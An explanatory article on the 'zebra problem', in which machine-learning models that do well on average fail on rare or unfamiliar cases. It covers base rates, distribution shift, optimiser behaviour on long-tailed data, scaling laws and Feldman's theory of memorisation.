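# The zebra problem: why AI systems trained on typical cases fail on rare ones

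## What is the zebra problem?

In American medical slang, a zebra is a surprising diagnosis, usually a rare disease. The word comes from a saying taught to medical students, "When you hear hoofbeats, think of horses, not zebras." Most coughs are colds, and a student who starts with an exotic explanation will usually be wrong.

The zebra problem is that a machine-learning system can score very well on average and still fail on rare, odd or unprecedented cases. This happens because the system learns from examples, and most examples are typical cases ("horses") rather than unusual ones ("zebras"). The problem matters because a good average can hide these failures, and because the unusual cases in medicine, weather forecasting and driving include some of the most dangerous ones.

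Most accounts credit the saying to Theodore Woodward, a professor at the University of Maryland School of Medicine in Baltimore, though the evidence is thin. Barry Popik's compilation *When you hear hoofbeats, think of horses, not zebras* reprints the account of John Sotos, a physician who spent twenty years looking for the source. In 1995 a doctor in one of Sotos's audiences remembered the phrase from his training in the 1950s and referred Sotos to Woodward, his former chief. Woodward agreed that he probably had something to do with it. His own version, from the late 1940s, was "Don't look for zebras on Greene Street", the street where the university's hospital stands. *Quote: When you hear hoofbeats look for horses not zebras*, by the quotation researcher Garson O'Toole (2017), classes this sort of evidence as "long delayed oral testimony". The earliest dated use it gives is from 5 October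 1962, by an unnamed doctor in Arkansas.

The street name matters because zebras are rare in Baltimore and common on the Serengeti. A 1975 newspaper version, which Popik also lists, includes an exception for anyone on the Serengeti. A condition's base rate, or prevalence, is how common it is before considering any evidence about the particular patient, and it depends on the place and time.

Neglect of the base rate is the error that the saying is meant to correct. Rare diseases make memorable lectures, memorable things come to mind easily, and beginners mistake that ease for probability. The logic website Fallacy Files gave a short proof in September 2025 that the advice is sound. Write $h$ for the horse, $z$ for the zebra and $e$ for the hoofbeats. By Bayes' theorem,

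$$P(h \mid e) = P(h)\,\frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e)}, \qquad P(z \mid e) = P(z)\,\frac{P(e \mid z)}{P(e)}.$$

If a horse and a zebra would make the same sound, then $P(e \mid h) = P(e \mid z)$, and the evidence multiplies both starting probabilities by the same factor. Whichever animal was more probable before the hoofbeats is still more probable after them.

### A rare disease and a telling sign

Real evidence rarely fits both explanations equally well. Take an invented disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, and a sign that appears in 90% of the people who have it and 1% of the people who do not. The sign is 90 times as common among the sick, which is strong evidence. In a population of one million the numbers come out like this:

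| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shows the sign | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Does not show it | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,089 people with the sign, 90 (about 0.9%) have the disease. The sign raises the chance of disease roughly ninetyfold, from 0.01%, but "horse" is still the right answer 99% of the time. A doctor or model that estimates the chance at 0.9% has made no mistake, even about the 90 patients who turn out to be ill.

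What to do about a 0.9% chance is a separate question. Suppose a further test settles the matter, and a missed case costs 1,000 times as much as a needless test. For a patient whose chance of disease is $p$, skipping the test has an expected cost of $1000p$ and running it has an expected cost of $1-p$. Testing is cheaper whenever

$$1000p > 1-p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{1001} \approx 0.1\%.$$

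The probability that a patient with the sign has the disease is almost nine times that threshold. Testing everyone with the sign would mean 9,999 needless tests, but testing none of them would miss 90 cases, which is as bad as 90,000 needless tests. So the right course is to test every patient with the sign, even though any one of them almost certainly does not have the disease.

A system can go wrong here even when its probabilities are perfect. A program that reports only the likeliest diagnosis in effect sets the threshold for action at around 50%, so it would send all 90 patients home. Someone can fix this by lowering the threshold, without changing the model.

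Now suppose the system cannot detect the sign at all, perhaps because its training data included too few examples. It then gives everyone the base rate of 0.01%, which is below the correct threshold of 0.1%, so nobody is tested. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the only way to catch the 100 sick people is to test the whole million. That would mean 999,900 needless tests, whereas missing all 100 cases is only as bad as 100,000 needless tests.

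In each of these situations, a patient with a rare disease goes home untested. Giving the rare explanation a low probability is correct reasoning, but a badly placed threshold and unrecognised evidence are failures. A report that an AI system "missed a zebra" doesn't by itself show which situation occurred.

Some experienced doctors have rejected this way of thinking. The diagnosticians A. McGehee Harvey, James Bordley II and Jeremiah Barondess wrote, in a passage that Popik reprints, that in an individual case "calculations of probability have no meaning", because the disease is either present or absent. That seems wrong for the 10,089 people with the sign, since someone has to decide whom to test before knowing who is ill. It is closer to right after a decisive test result, when the base rate hardly matters.

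### What a model learns from

Whether a system picks up a sign depends partly on how it learns. A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Engineers give it training data, which in the simplest setting are cases with the right answers attached, such as photographs labeled with the name of the animal in each. A loss function measures the model's error on each case as a number. If a photograph shows a dog, the loss is higher when the model gives "dog" a probability of 60% than when it gives 99%. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss.

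The training distribution is the mix of cases, with their frequencies, from which the training data came. For a wildlife camera in a North American wood, it might contain a lot of raccoons at night and very few by day. In the notation of Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, a model $f$ with loss $\ell$ on a distribution $P$ of inputs $x$ and answers $y$ has the average loss

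$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

Average loss hides failures on rare cases. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats a distribution as a mixture of groups, where group $g$ makes up a share $\alpha_g$ of all cases. The average loss of a model $f$ is then $\sum_g \alpha_g R_g(f)$, where $R_g(f)$ is its average loss within group $g$. A group that makes up 1 in 10,000 cases adds only one ten-thousandth of its own loss to this sum. In the population above, a model that labeled everybody healthy would be right 99.99% of the time.

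Many such groups, each rare, can add up to a noticeable share of all cases. This is called a long tail. If a thousand diseases each affected 1 person in 10,000, and nobody had two, together they would affect about a tenth of the population. Sara Beery, a computer scientist who works on recognising species in camera images, gave an example of the problem in a 2024 lecture at MIT. Some robot vacuum cleaners kept driving over dog mess and smearing it around the house, so a team collected a large and varied set of pictures of dog mess. This dealt with only one of the rare cases. One owner replied that he wished they had collected rugs as well, because his robot mistook black stripes for cliffs and would only clean one small patch.

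### When the mix changes

The usual theory assumes that the cases a model is used on come from the same distribution as its training data. Beery told her students, "This is never true in the real world." Seasons change, manufacturers update their cameras, and things that used to be rare become common. Any difference between the training distribution and the distribution in use is called a distribution shift. Zhao sorts shifts by which part of the distribution changes and which stays the same.

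| Shift | What changes | What holds still | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate | The inputs, $P(x)$ | The right answer for a given input, $P(y \mid x)$ | A vision system learns from daytime images and then works at night |
| Label | How common each answer is, $P(y)$ | What each class looks like, $P(x \mid y)$ | An epidemic makes a rare infection common, with the same symptoms |
| Concept | The right answer for a given input, $P(y \mid x)$ | Often the inputs | Doctors lower the blood pressure that counts as hypertension |
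| Subpopulation | The share of each group | What cases inside each group look like | A clinic treats mostly children, who were a small minority in training |

Label shift is the mathematical version of the Serengeti exception. Suppose the invented disease becomes a hundred times as common, so that 1 person in 100 has it, while the sign remains as common as before among both the sick and the healthy. A patient with the sign now has a 48% chance of being ill, but a model that still uses the old base rate will put that chance at 0.9%. Beery notes that someone who knows the new frequencies can correct the model's outputs with a simple Bayesian adjustment, without more training.

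Usage of the term "label shift" varies. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates it with the arrival of a completely new class. It seems better to treat that case separately, because arithmetic can correct for a changed base rate but not for a class missing from the model's set of labels.

Subpopulation shift can lower a model's accuracy even when no new kinds of case appear. One of the chest X-ray collections that Yang and colleagues used has 338,134 training images. The largest group holds 88.5% of them, and the smallest holds 574 images, about 0.2%. A model that was right 50% of the time on the smallest group and 95% of the time on the rest would have an overall accuracy of 94.9%, so the weakness would be hard to notice from that figure. At a clinic where the same group made up a fifth of the patients,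 accuracy would fall to 86%.

Each of these names applies only if the assumption in the third column of the table holds. Zhao says the most common mistake is naming a shift without checking whether the part assumed to be stable actually is. For instance, an epidemic may also bring people to hospital earlier in their illness. The typical patient with the infection then looks different from before, and the correction for label shift no longer applies.

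Distribution shift describes a whole population of cases, but a single case can also be out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it is unlike anything the training distribution would be expected to produce. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates this with a model that learns a sine curve from points between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. Inside that range, the model interpolates between its training points and follows the curve well. Outside it, the model extrapolates, and its predictions drift away from the true curve. He describes failure there as "almost guaranteed". That fits his example but looks too strong as a general claim, since a model that had learned the periodic formula would continue the curve correctly, although the training points don't ensure that a model will learn it.

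Rare cases differ from out-of-distribution cases, though a small training set can blur the distinction. Ten million patient records would include about 1,000 people with a disease that affects 1 in 10,000. A set of 5,000 records would include 0.5 cases on average, and about 61% of such sets would include none. The disease belongs to the training distribution either way, but a model trained on a set with no cases has no more examples of it than of a new disease.

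### Four kinds of unusual case

"Unusual" covers several situations that call for different remedies, and four of them are worth keeping apart.

Some cases are *rare but present in training*. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign that appears in only a few training images. The model has a label for the sign but too few examples to guarantee that it learns the sign. They distinguish this from a sign that the model fails to learn because of how engineers set up the training, a gap that more pictures of the sign might not close.

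A rare case can also be *an unusual version of a common class*. Beery's cameras photograph plenty of raccoons, mostly at night, and her models do much worse on raccoons by day even though the training images include some. Counting images per species would never reveal the problem, because raccoons are common overall and only the daytime ones are rare. The model can use darkness as a shortcut, a feature that goes along with the right answer in typical cases without being what makes it right. Yang and colleagues account for this by describing each case with both a label (raccoon) and attributes (night, day). An attribute may be scarce in training or missing altogether. In Valdenegro-Toro's example of a missing attribute, a model learns dogs from photographs and then has to recognise drawings of dogs.

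Other cases are *more extreme than anything seen*. Hodge and colleagues mention rain or fog heavier than the maximum that a vehicle's designers anticipated. The kind of input is familiar and only the amount is new, as with the sine curve beyond $\pi$. Collecting more data from ordinary days does little to help, because those days fall within the range already seen.

Finally, a case may be *entirely new*. Most classifiers rely on what Valdenegro-Toro calls the closed set assumption, that the classes in the training data are the only ones that exist. A model trained only on cats and dogs will label a horse as one or the other because those are its only possible outputs. The number of unknown classes is unlimited, so nobody can collect examples of them all in advance. The best available response is to flag the case as unknown, which requires a way to detect such cases.

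Whether a case is an unusual version of a common class or something entirely new depends partly on the model's list of possible answers. Early in 2020, COVID-19 would have been an unusual version of a common class for a program that sorted chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", and the program could have classified it correctly. A program that had to name the virus would have had no correct answer on its list, because the virus was entirely new.

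## Why does ordinary training learn rare cases last?

Suppose 10 cases in a training set of 10,000 are rare. A model that gets all ten wrong can still be 99.9% accurate. At the start of training, when the model does about equally badly on every case, those ten contribute only 0.1% of the average loss. At that point, a change that doubled the loss on all ten and cut the loss on the other 9,990 by 1% would still lower the average.

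Later in training, once the loss on the common cases has fallen to a thousandth of its starting value, ten rare cases whose loss hasn't fallen make up half of the average loss. Learning those ten would then lower the average as much as removing all the remaining loss on the common cases. So averaging alone explains why training learns rare cases late, but it doesn't show that training never learns them. Whether it does depends largely on whether it runs long enough.

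### The average patient fallacy

*The Average Patient Fallacy* (Azhir, Murphy and Estiri, 2025) applies the averaging argument to hospitals. It describes a healthy 23-year-old who took the antibiotic Bactrim for acne and developed acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. Her doctors came to suspect a very rare reaction to the drug. Her hospital's AI early-warning system never raised an alert. It had been trained mostly on people whose lungs had failed after sepsis, pneumonia or trauma, and it relied on signs such as positive cultures, but her blood cultures were sterile.

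The fallacy in the title of Azhir and colleagues' paper is a bias toward the most common kind of patient, which makes a model worse on rare but critical ones. They explain it using the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each of the model's adjustable numbers changed slightly. Gradient descent trains a model in many small steps, each moving those numbers in the direction that lowers the loss. If rare cases make up a share $\pi$ of the data, they calculate that the rare cases' pull on the model is at most $\pi/(1-\pi)$ times that of the common cases. For 10 rare cases in 10,000, this limit is 1/999.

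This is about right when a typical rare case and a typical common case produce gradients of the same size, as they roughly do early in training. It can't stay right throughout, because gradient descent settles where the total gradient is zero. At that point, the combined gradient from the rare cases and the combined gradient from the common cases must be equal and opposite, or both zero.

A model with a single adjustable number $w$ shows what can go wrong even so. Suppose $w$ ought to be 0 for common cases and 1 for rare ones. The average squared error is

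$$(1-\pi)\,w^2 + \pi\,(w-1)^2,$$

which is smallest at $w = \pi$. With $\pi = 0.001$ the model settles at 0.001, almost exactly what suits the common cases. So the fallacy is real for a model that has to compromise. A model with enough adjustable numbers to treat the two groups differently can get both right, and for that model the problem is speed.

Azhir and colleagues offer clinical vignettes but no experiments, and one vignette fits the mechanism poorly. Tumours with a mutation in the EGFR gene make up 10–15% of non-small-cell lung cancers in Western populations. Nearly 70% of patients with these tumours respond to a certain class of drugs, compared with 10% of unselected patients. Since 15% of 70% is 10.5%, the mutated tumours could account for practically all of the responses. A model without the gene test result will predict about 10% for everybody because it lacks the input that distinguishes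 these patients. A group that makes up a tenth of the data is not rare, and a model given the test result should learn the difference without much trouble.

Massachusetts General Hospital's *The Average Patient Fallacy* (2025) gives sound advice to report accuracy on rare cases separately. Its web version opens with a joke about a biostatistician who shoots once to the left of a duck and once to the right, and counts the average as a hit. Loss functions are a little better than that, because misses on opposite sides both raise the loss instead of cancelling out.

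### One step size for every case

A toy problem shows where the delay comes from. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, give each class $k$ its own number $w_k$, which should end at zero, and a loss of $\tfrac12 w_k^2$. The average weights each class by its frequency $\pi_k$. A gradient step of size $\alpha$ then changes $w_k$ to

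$$(1-\alpha\pi_k)\,w_k.$$

Take $\alpha = 1$ and two classes, one with 99.9% of the data and one with 0.1%. After one step, the common class has 0.1% of its error left, while the rare class has 99.9% and needs 693 steps to halve its error. A much larger step size would help the rare class, but both classes have to share it, and the common class's error would overshoot zero by more each step, causing training to diverge.

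In this problem, a class that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long to learn. That seems tolerable, since a learner would wait ten times as long to see such a case anyway.

### Noise from ambiguous common cases

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that the delay can be far worse. They work at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and they start from the ambiguity of ordinary driving. A driver can often merge left or right equally safely, but the recording shows only what one driver did. Even if a model correctly gives each choice a 50% probability, training on each such recording still adjusts it, sometimes toward "left" and sometimes toward "right".

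The argument uses a small artificial network with one hidden layer and inputs of dimension $d$. In nine steps out of ten, the network receives a common case, whose label is picked at random, with equal odds, from two correct answers. In the remaining steps, it receives one of many rare kinds of case, each with one fixed answer. Training is by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step uses one randomly drawn case or a small batch of them.

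To learn a particular rare kind of case, the network has to move one quantity in its hidden layer in the right direction. A case with probability $p$ appears about $pT$ times in $T$ steps and pushes that quantity in the same direction each time, so the total signal is about $pT$.

Common cases push on the same quantity, up or down at random. Each push is small, because a generic direction in $d$-dimensional space has only about $1/\sqrt d$ of its length along any one axis. Random pushes partly cancel, so after $T$ steps they add up to about $\sqrt T$ times the size of one push, or $\sqrt{T/d}$. Hence

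$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{pT}{\sqrt{T/d}} = p\sqrt{Td}.$$

The network can learn the case reliably only when this ratio is at least about 1, which requires

$$T \gtrsim \frac{1}{d\,p^2}.$$

For a case that occurs once in a million steps, in a network with $d = 1000$, the numbers are:

| Steps | Signal (times the case has appeared) | Noise | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
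| 1 million | 1 | 32 | 0.03 |
| 100 million | 100 | 316 | 0.32 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

The model meets the case about once in a million steps and needs a billion steps, or about 1,000 examples, to learn it. A case ten times rarer would need 100 billion steps and 10,000 examples, so a rarer case needs more of both. This applies only when $p$ is below $1/d$, here one in 1,000. Above that frequency, the formula gives fewer steps than it takes to meet the case once, and the noise is no longer the obstacle.

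### From one rare case to the whole tail

The same formula predicts how fast the total error falls as data accumulate, if we assume that the $i$-th most common kind of case has a frequency proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above 1. A smaller $\beta$ means a heavier tail, with more of the total probability in rare kinds.

Suppose the model has learned every kind up to rank $i$ and none beyond. Its remaining error $\epsilon$ is roughly the combined frequency of everything it has yet to learn:

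$$\epsilon \approx \sum_{j \ge i} j^{-\beta} \approx i^{\,1-\beta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad i \approx \epsilon^{-1/(\beta-1)}.$$

(These approximations ignore constant factors.) The frequency of the kind at that rank is then

$$p_i \approx i^{-\beta} \approx \epsilon^{\,\beta/(\beta-1)}.$$

Putting this into $T \approx 1/(d\,p_i^2)$ gives

$$T \approx \frac{1}{d\,\epsilon^{\,2\beta/(\beta-1)}}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \epsilon \approx (dT)^{-(\beta-1)/(2\beta)}.$$

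For comparison, the last column of the next table covers an ideal learner that needs to see each kind of case only once, so $T \approx 1/p_i$. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do not make this comparison.

| $\beta$ | Error falls as | Data needed to halve the error | The same, if one sighting were enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $T^{-0.25}$ | 16 times as much | 4 times |
| 1.5 | $T^{-0.17}$ | 64 times | 8 times |
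| 1.25 | $T^{-0.1}$ | 1,024 times | 32 times |

Even the ideal learner slows down badly as the tail gets heavier, because it has to wait for rare cases to turn up. The noise then squares the time needed to learn them.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe $\beta = 2$ as "a moderate tail like natural language", which is hard to reconcile with the usual model of word frequencies. Kunstner and colleagues state that model, Zipf's law, as the $k$-th most frequent word having a frequency proportional to $1/k$, so $\beta$ is 1. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the predicted exponent approaches zero, and more data would hardly improve a model. Language models do improve with more data, so either words are the wrong unit to count or some part of the argument is too pessimistic.

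### Does the Chinchilla paper support it?

As evidence from real systems, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite the "Chinchilla law", named after a 2022 language model. By their account, the error falls as $T^{-\alpha}$, where $T$ is the amount of data and $\alpha$ is below 0.1. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, cutting the error a hundredfold would take $10^{20}$ times as much data.

That is not the exponent in the Chinchilla paper. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

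$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}},$$

where $N$ is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. The constant 1.69 is irreducible loss, the part that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent for data is 0.28, and at that rate a hundredfold cut in the data term takes about 14 million times as much data. This is a huge number, but it's smaller than $10^{20}$ by a factor of several trillion.

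Reanalyses put the exponent higher still. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and got 0.37. It traced part of the discrepancy to fitting software that had stopped too early. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) fitted each model size separately and found values from about 0.3 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.41.

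The figure below 0.1 may come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which reports an exponent of 0.095 for data. Its formula has no constant for irreducible loss, and Barkeshli and colleagues show that leaving it out can make exponents look less than half as large as they are. The error in the Mobileye derivation can fall to zero, so the fair comparison is with the part of the loss that more data can remove.

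The corrected exponents are still lower than classical theory would suggest, so the slowdown needs explaining, but they give little support to this particular explanation. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with AdamW, an optimiser that behaves differently from plain SGD on rare cases. A power-law curve also doesn't require a heavy tail. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict random walks on a random graph whose frequencies followed no power law, and the loss still fell as a power of the amount of data. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) gives a rival explanation, which predicts an exponent of 0.185 for one collection of text. The prediction is based on how quickly correlations between words fade with distance and how much a longer context helps to predict the next word.

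### How far the noise argument reaches

The derivation depends on strong assumptions, including that 90% of the training cases have coin-flip labels, which is why the noise persists. If common cases had clear answers, their gradients would fade as the model learned them, and so would the noise. The argument therefore applies better to driving than to recognising animals in well-labelled photographs.

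The derivation also lets noise build up over all $T$ steps, even though the noise should stop once the network gets close to the good solution that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua show exists. In that solution, the hidden units for rare cases stay off whenever a common case comes in, and a unit of this type receives no gradient while it is off.

The labels of the rare cases are arbitrary, so learning one teaches the network nothing useful about the others. Real rare cases often have something in common. A car that skids on ice and a car that skids on gravel need similar corrections, and a network that picked up the similarity would need fewer examples of each. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deep networks would do worse than their simple one because noise compounds across layers. They don't weigh this against the chance that deeper networks share more of what they learn between cases.

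They also refer to "fundamental information-theoretic limits", which is too strong. Each rare case in their construction has one fixed answer, so a program that stored every answer it saw would need to see each case only once. The billion steps are a limit on SGD in this setting, because the data contain the necessary information long before then.

They report no experiment, not even a simulation of their own small network. Their article ends by presenting Mobileye's Meteor agent as a way around the problem, so the company has a commercial interest in the conclusion that collecting more data isn't enough. That interest doesn't make the algebra wrong, but it is a good reason to want an independent test.

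### Optimisers that even out the steps

Developers of language models mostly use Adam or a variant of it instead of plain SGD. Adam divides the step for each adjustable number by a running measure of the recent size of that number's gradients. Sign descent is a cruder version that keeps only the direction of each gradient and moves every number by the same amount. In the toy problem above, sign descent removes the frequency $\pi_k$ from the update, so the model learns rare and common classes at the same speed.

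In 2024, Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on Wikipedia text and sorted the words by frequency into groups that each held about 10% of the data. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all of them.

The researchers then created the same problem in images. They started with a standard set of handwritten digits, which has ten classes of about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes of five images each. They made the new classes by copying digits and putting a barcode in the corner of each copy. The new classes made up half of the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam learned both halves.

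This slowdown has a different cause from the one in the Mobileye argument, since it appeared even when every step used the whole training set, which removes sampling noise. For a simplified problem, Kunstner and colleagues proved that the loss on class $k$ after time $t$ shrinks like $1/(\pi_k t)$ under gradient descent and like $e^{-ct}$ under sign descent, where $c$ does not depend on how common the class is. So a class that is a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as long to reach the same loss under gradient descent, but no longer under sign descent. They also point out that imbalance doesn't always slow learning, because gradient descent can fit every class quickly when the inputs hardly overlap. They mostly measured loss on the training data, and a model that fits all five training images of a rare class perfectly can still fail on a new one.

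Yadav, Xie and Li (2025, revised 2026), in *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, reduced the problem further, to a model that learns nothing except how often each of $d$ words occurs, with frequencies that follow Zipf's law. The gradient for each word is the model's current probability minus the true one. For a rare word both are tiny, so gradient descent takes tiny steps, although the number that controls the word's probability has a long way to go. After $T$ steps on exact gradients, the loss is above the best possible value by at most

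$$\frac{d}{4T}\ \text{ for gradient descent}, \qquad \frac{(\log d)^2 \log T}{4T}\ \text{ for sign descent}.$$

To guarantee a loss within 0.1 of the best, these bounds require the following numbers of steps:

| Words in the vocabulary | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 25,000 | about 1,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,500,000 | about 4,000 |

An upper bound could be loose, so Yadav and colleagues also proved a lower bound for gradient descent. If the step size doesn't depend on the vocabulary, the number of steps needed to get within a small fixed error of the best loss grows almost in proportion to $d$. A step size that grows with the vocabulary eventually makes training unstable.

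Sign descent's advantage over SGD depends on large batches. Suppose each step uses a single word of text, and a certain word has a frequency of 1 in 10,000. Sign descent pushes that word's probability down in the 9,999 steps where it is absent and up by the same amount in the one step where it appears, so the model can't learn the word. With a 10,000-word vocabulary, sign descent did worse than SGD at batch sizes of 64 and 1,024, and better at 32,768.

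When Yadav and colleagues fixed the total amount of text instead of the number of steps, the comparison reversed. For large amounts of text, their bound for well-tuned SGD with single-word batches is better than their bound for sign descent. Sign descent saves steps, but the proofs don't show that it saves data, and data are scarce for most rare cases. Adam did well on the same model in experiments with exact gradients, but nobody has yet proved why.

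Adam also probably would not remove the noise that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe. It divides each parameter's step by that step's usual size, which scales the signal and the noise together and leaves the ratio between them about the same. Adam deals with steps that are too small, which is the part of the problem with good experimental support.

### Which cases gain from large steps

The size of the steps also affects which cases a model learns first. Large steps overshoot where the loss curves sharply, and gradient descent often ends up hovering at the "edge of stability", the point where any sharper curve would make training unstable. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained a small network on 10,000 images to tell cars from trucks. When training reached the edge, they split the run into two copies,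 keeping the step size in one and halving it in the other.

Kwag and colleagues tracked four groups of 50 images each. They compared the copies by number of steps multiplied by step size, so the copy with small steps was not at a disadvantage. The copy with large steps learned faster on atypical images with correct labels and on typical images with wrong labels. The copy with small steps learned faster on ordinary images and on those near the boundary between the classes. Large steps therefore sped up learning on unusual examples but slowed it somewhat on typical ones.

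The benefit for atypical images depended on two conditions. First, the images had to be atypical in the same way. When Kwag and colleagues shifted each image by the same distance but in its own random direction, most of the advantage disappeared. Second, the gradients had to stay large. They did with squared error, but with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the gradients fade once the model is confident and right. With that loss, only the mislabelled images gained.

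The networks were small and used the whole training set at every step, and the effect weakened as the number of classes grew, so it may not carry over to large models. If it does, large steps might help with a group of rare cases that all differ from the usual picture in the same way, such as the raccoons that Beery's cameras photograph by day. They would do little for a case that resembles no other, and if the data set has errors, they could make the network learn wrong labels faster.

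## How many examples of a rare thing does a model need?

Changing the optimiser doesn't help with a disease that never appears in the training data. How often a model will encounter such a disease depends only on the data, and a simple count gives a good estimate.

### Estimating what the data leave out

Suppose a hospital has 100,000 patient records, in which 2,000 diagnoses appear exactly once. If we remove one record at random and treat it as the next patient's, its diagnosis will be missing from the other 99,999 only if it was one of those 2,000, which has a 2,000/100,000 chance. So about 2% of new patients will have a diagnosis that is not in the records.

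This is the Good–Turing estimate. According to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), it goes back to the work of Alan Turing and Irving J. Good in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. Biologists now use it to judge how many more genomes they need to sequence. If $N_1$ kinds appear exactly once among $n$ cases, then

$$\text{missing mass} \approx \frac{N_1}{n},$$

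where the missing mass is the total probability of all the kinds not yet seen.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's worst-case mean squared error is between 0.608/$n$ and 0.618/$n$. For 100,000 records, that means a typical error of at most 0.25 percentage points, which is small compared with 2% but large compared with 0.01%. If no diagnosis appeared exactly once, the estimate would be zero, even though a disease that affects one patient in a million could still turn up. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no estimator can guarantee a small relative error for every distribution. The estimate also assumes that new patients come from the same distribution as the old ones, so it can't be used to predict an epidemic.

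The same trick estimates the share of new patients whose diagnosis appears exactly once in the records. If one record is removed at random, it has exactly one match among the rest when its diagnosis appeared twice. If 800 diagnoses appear twice, they account for 1,600 of the 100,000 records, or 1.6%. So about 1.6% of new patients will have a diagnosis for which the model has only one example to learn from.

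### Learning from a single example

The traditional advice is to ignore one-off examples, since they may be flukes or mistakes. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that on long-tailed data a model has to memorise them to come near the best possible accuracy. He measures how far a training algorithm memorises example $i$ by

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{right on } i \text{ after training with } i] - \Pr[\text{right on } i \text{ after training without } i].$$

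The score is high when the model gets the example right but could not have predicted its label from the rest of the data.

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subgroups, like Beery's raccoons by night and by day. Some one-off examples come from subgroups so rare that another member will probably never appear, so memorising them doesn't improve accuracy. Others come from subgroups with a frequency of around $1/n$, and memorising one of these improves accuracy on the whole subgroup. A single example isn't enough to tell the two kinds apart, so the model has to memorise both. In long-tailed data, subgroups with frequencies near $1/n$ together make up too large a share of the data to ignore.

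His theorem puts a price on not doing so:

$$\text{error} \ge \text{best possible error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{number of one-off examples the model gets wrong}).$$

Here $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subgroup that has appeared exactly once. In the hospital it would be 1.6% divided by 2,000, or 0.8 patients in 100,000.

Feldman works through a case with 50,000 kinds, 50,000 training examples and frequencies that follow Zipf's law. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, so by the Good–Turing estimate, about 17% of new cases are of an unseen kind. With ten equally common labels, a guess on those cases is wrong 90% of the time, so the lowest possible overall error is about 15%. A model that doesn't fit these single examples has an error about 7 points higher.

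One example is enough in this model because every member of a subgroup has the same answer, and learning one member carries over to the others. Both are strong assumptions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, accepts the proofs but finds it unclear how far they apply to more typical data sets.

Limiting memorisation seems to reduce accuracy in practice. Some training methods protect privacy by limiting how much any single record influences the model. Feldman cites an experiment in which such a method lowered accuracy on images of digits from 92.8% to 82.7%. His theory predicts that accuracy drops most for rare subgroups.

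Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the photographs, and for each photograph compared the networks trained on it with the rest. Retraining a network without each photograph in turn would have taken far too long.

About 32% of the training photographs had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing all of these lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. Feldman and Zhang also found that accuracy on 1,462 test photographs, 2.9% of the test set, depended noticeably on individual memorised photographs. For 1,298 of them, it depended on only one, which usually looked like the test photograph.

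These pairs are good evidence that the mechanism exists, since a single training photograph helped the network with a similar new one. But the effect on overall accuracy was modest. The memorised third of ImageNet added only 0.8 percentage points more than a random third did, partly because it included outliers and mislabelled photographs.

### When errors drown out the rare case

A single example is much less useful when the data contain errors. *Learning with Rare Cases and Small Disjuncts* (Weiss, 1995) studied this with programs that learn sets of rules. A "small disjunct" is a rule that covers only a few training cases. Holte, Acker and Porter had reported in 1989 that such rules were often much less accurate than rules that covered many.

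Weiss made up 32 kinds of case, each described by five yes-or-no attributes. The most common kinds were 16 times as frequent as the rarest. He then corrupted 5% of the attribute values. The rules learned from this data were wrong on 15.5% of the most common cases and 36.0% of the rarest. When he made all 32 kinds equally common, rules that covered few training examples did about as well as rules that covered many.

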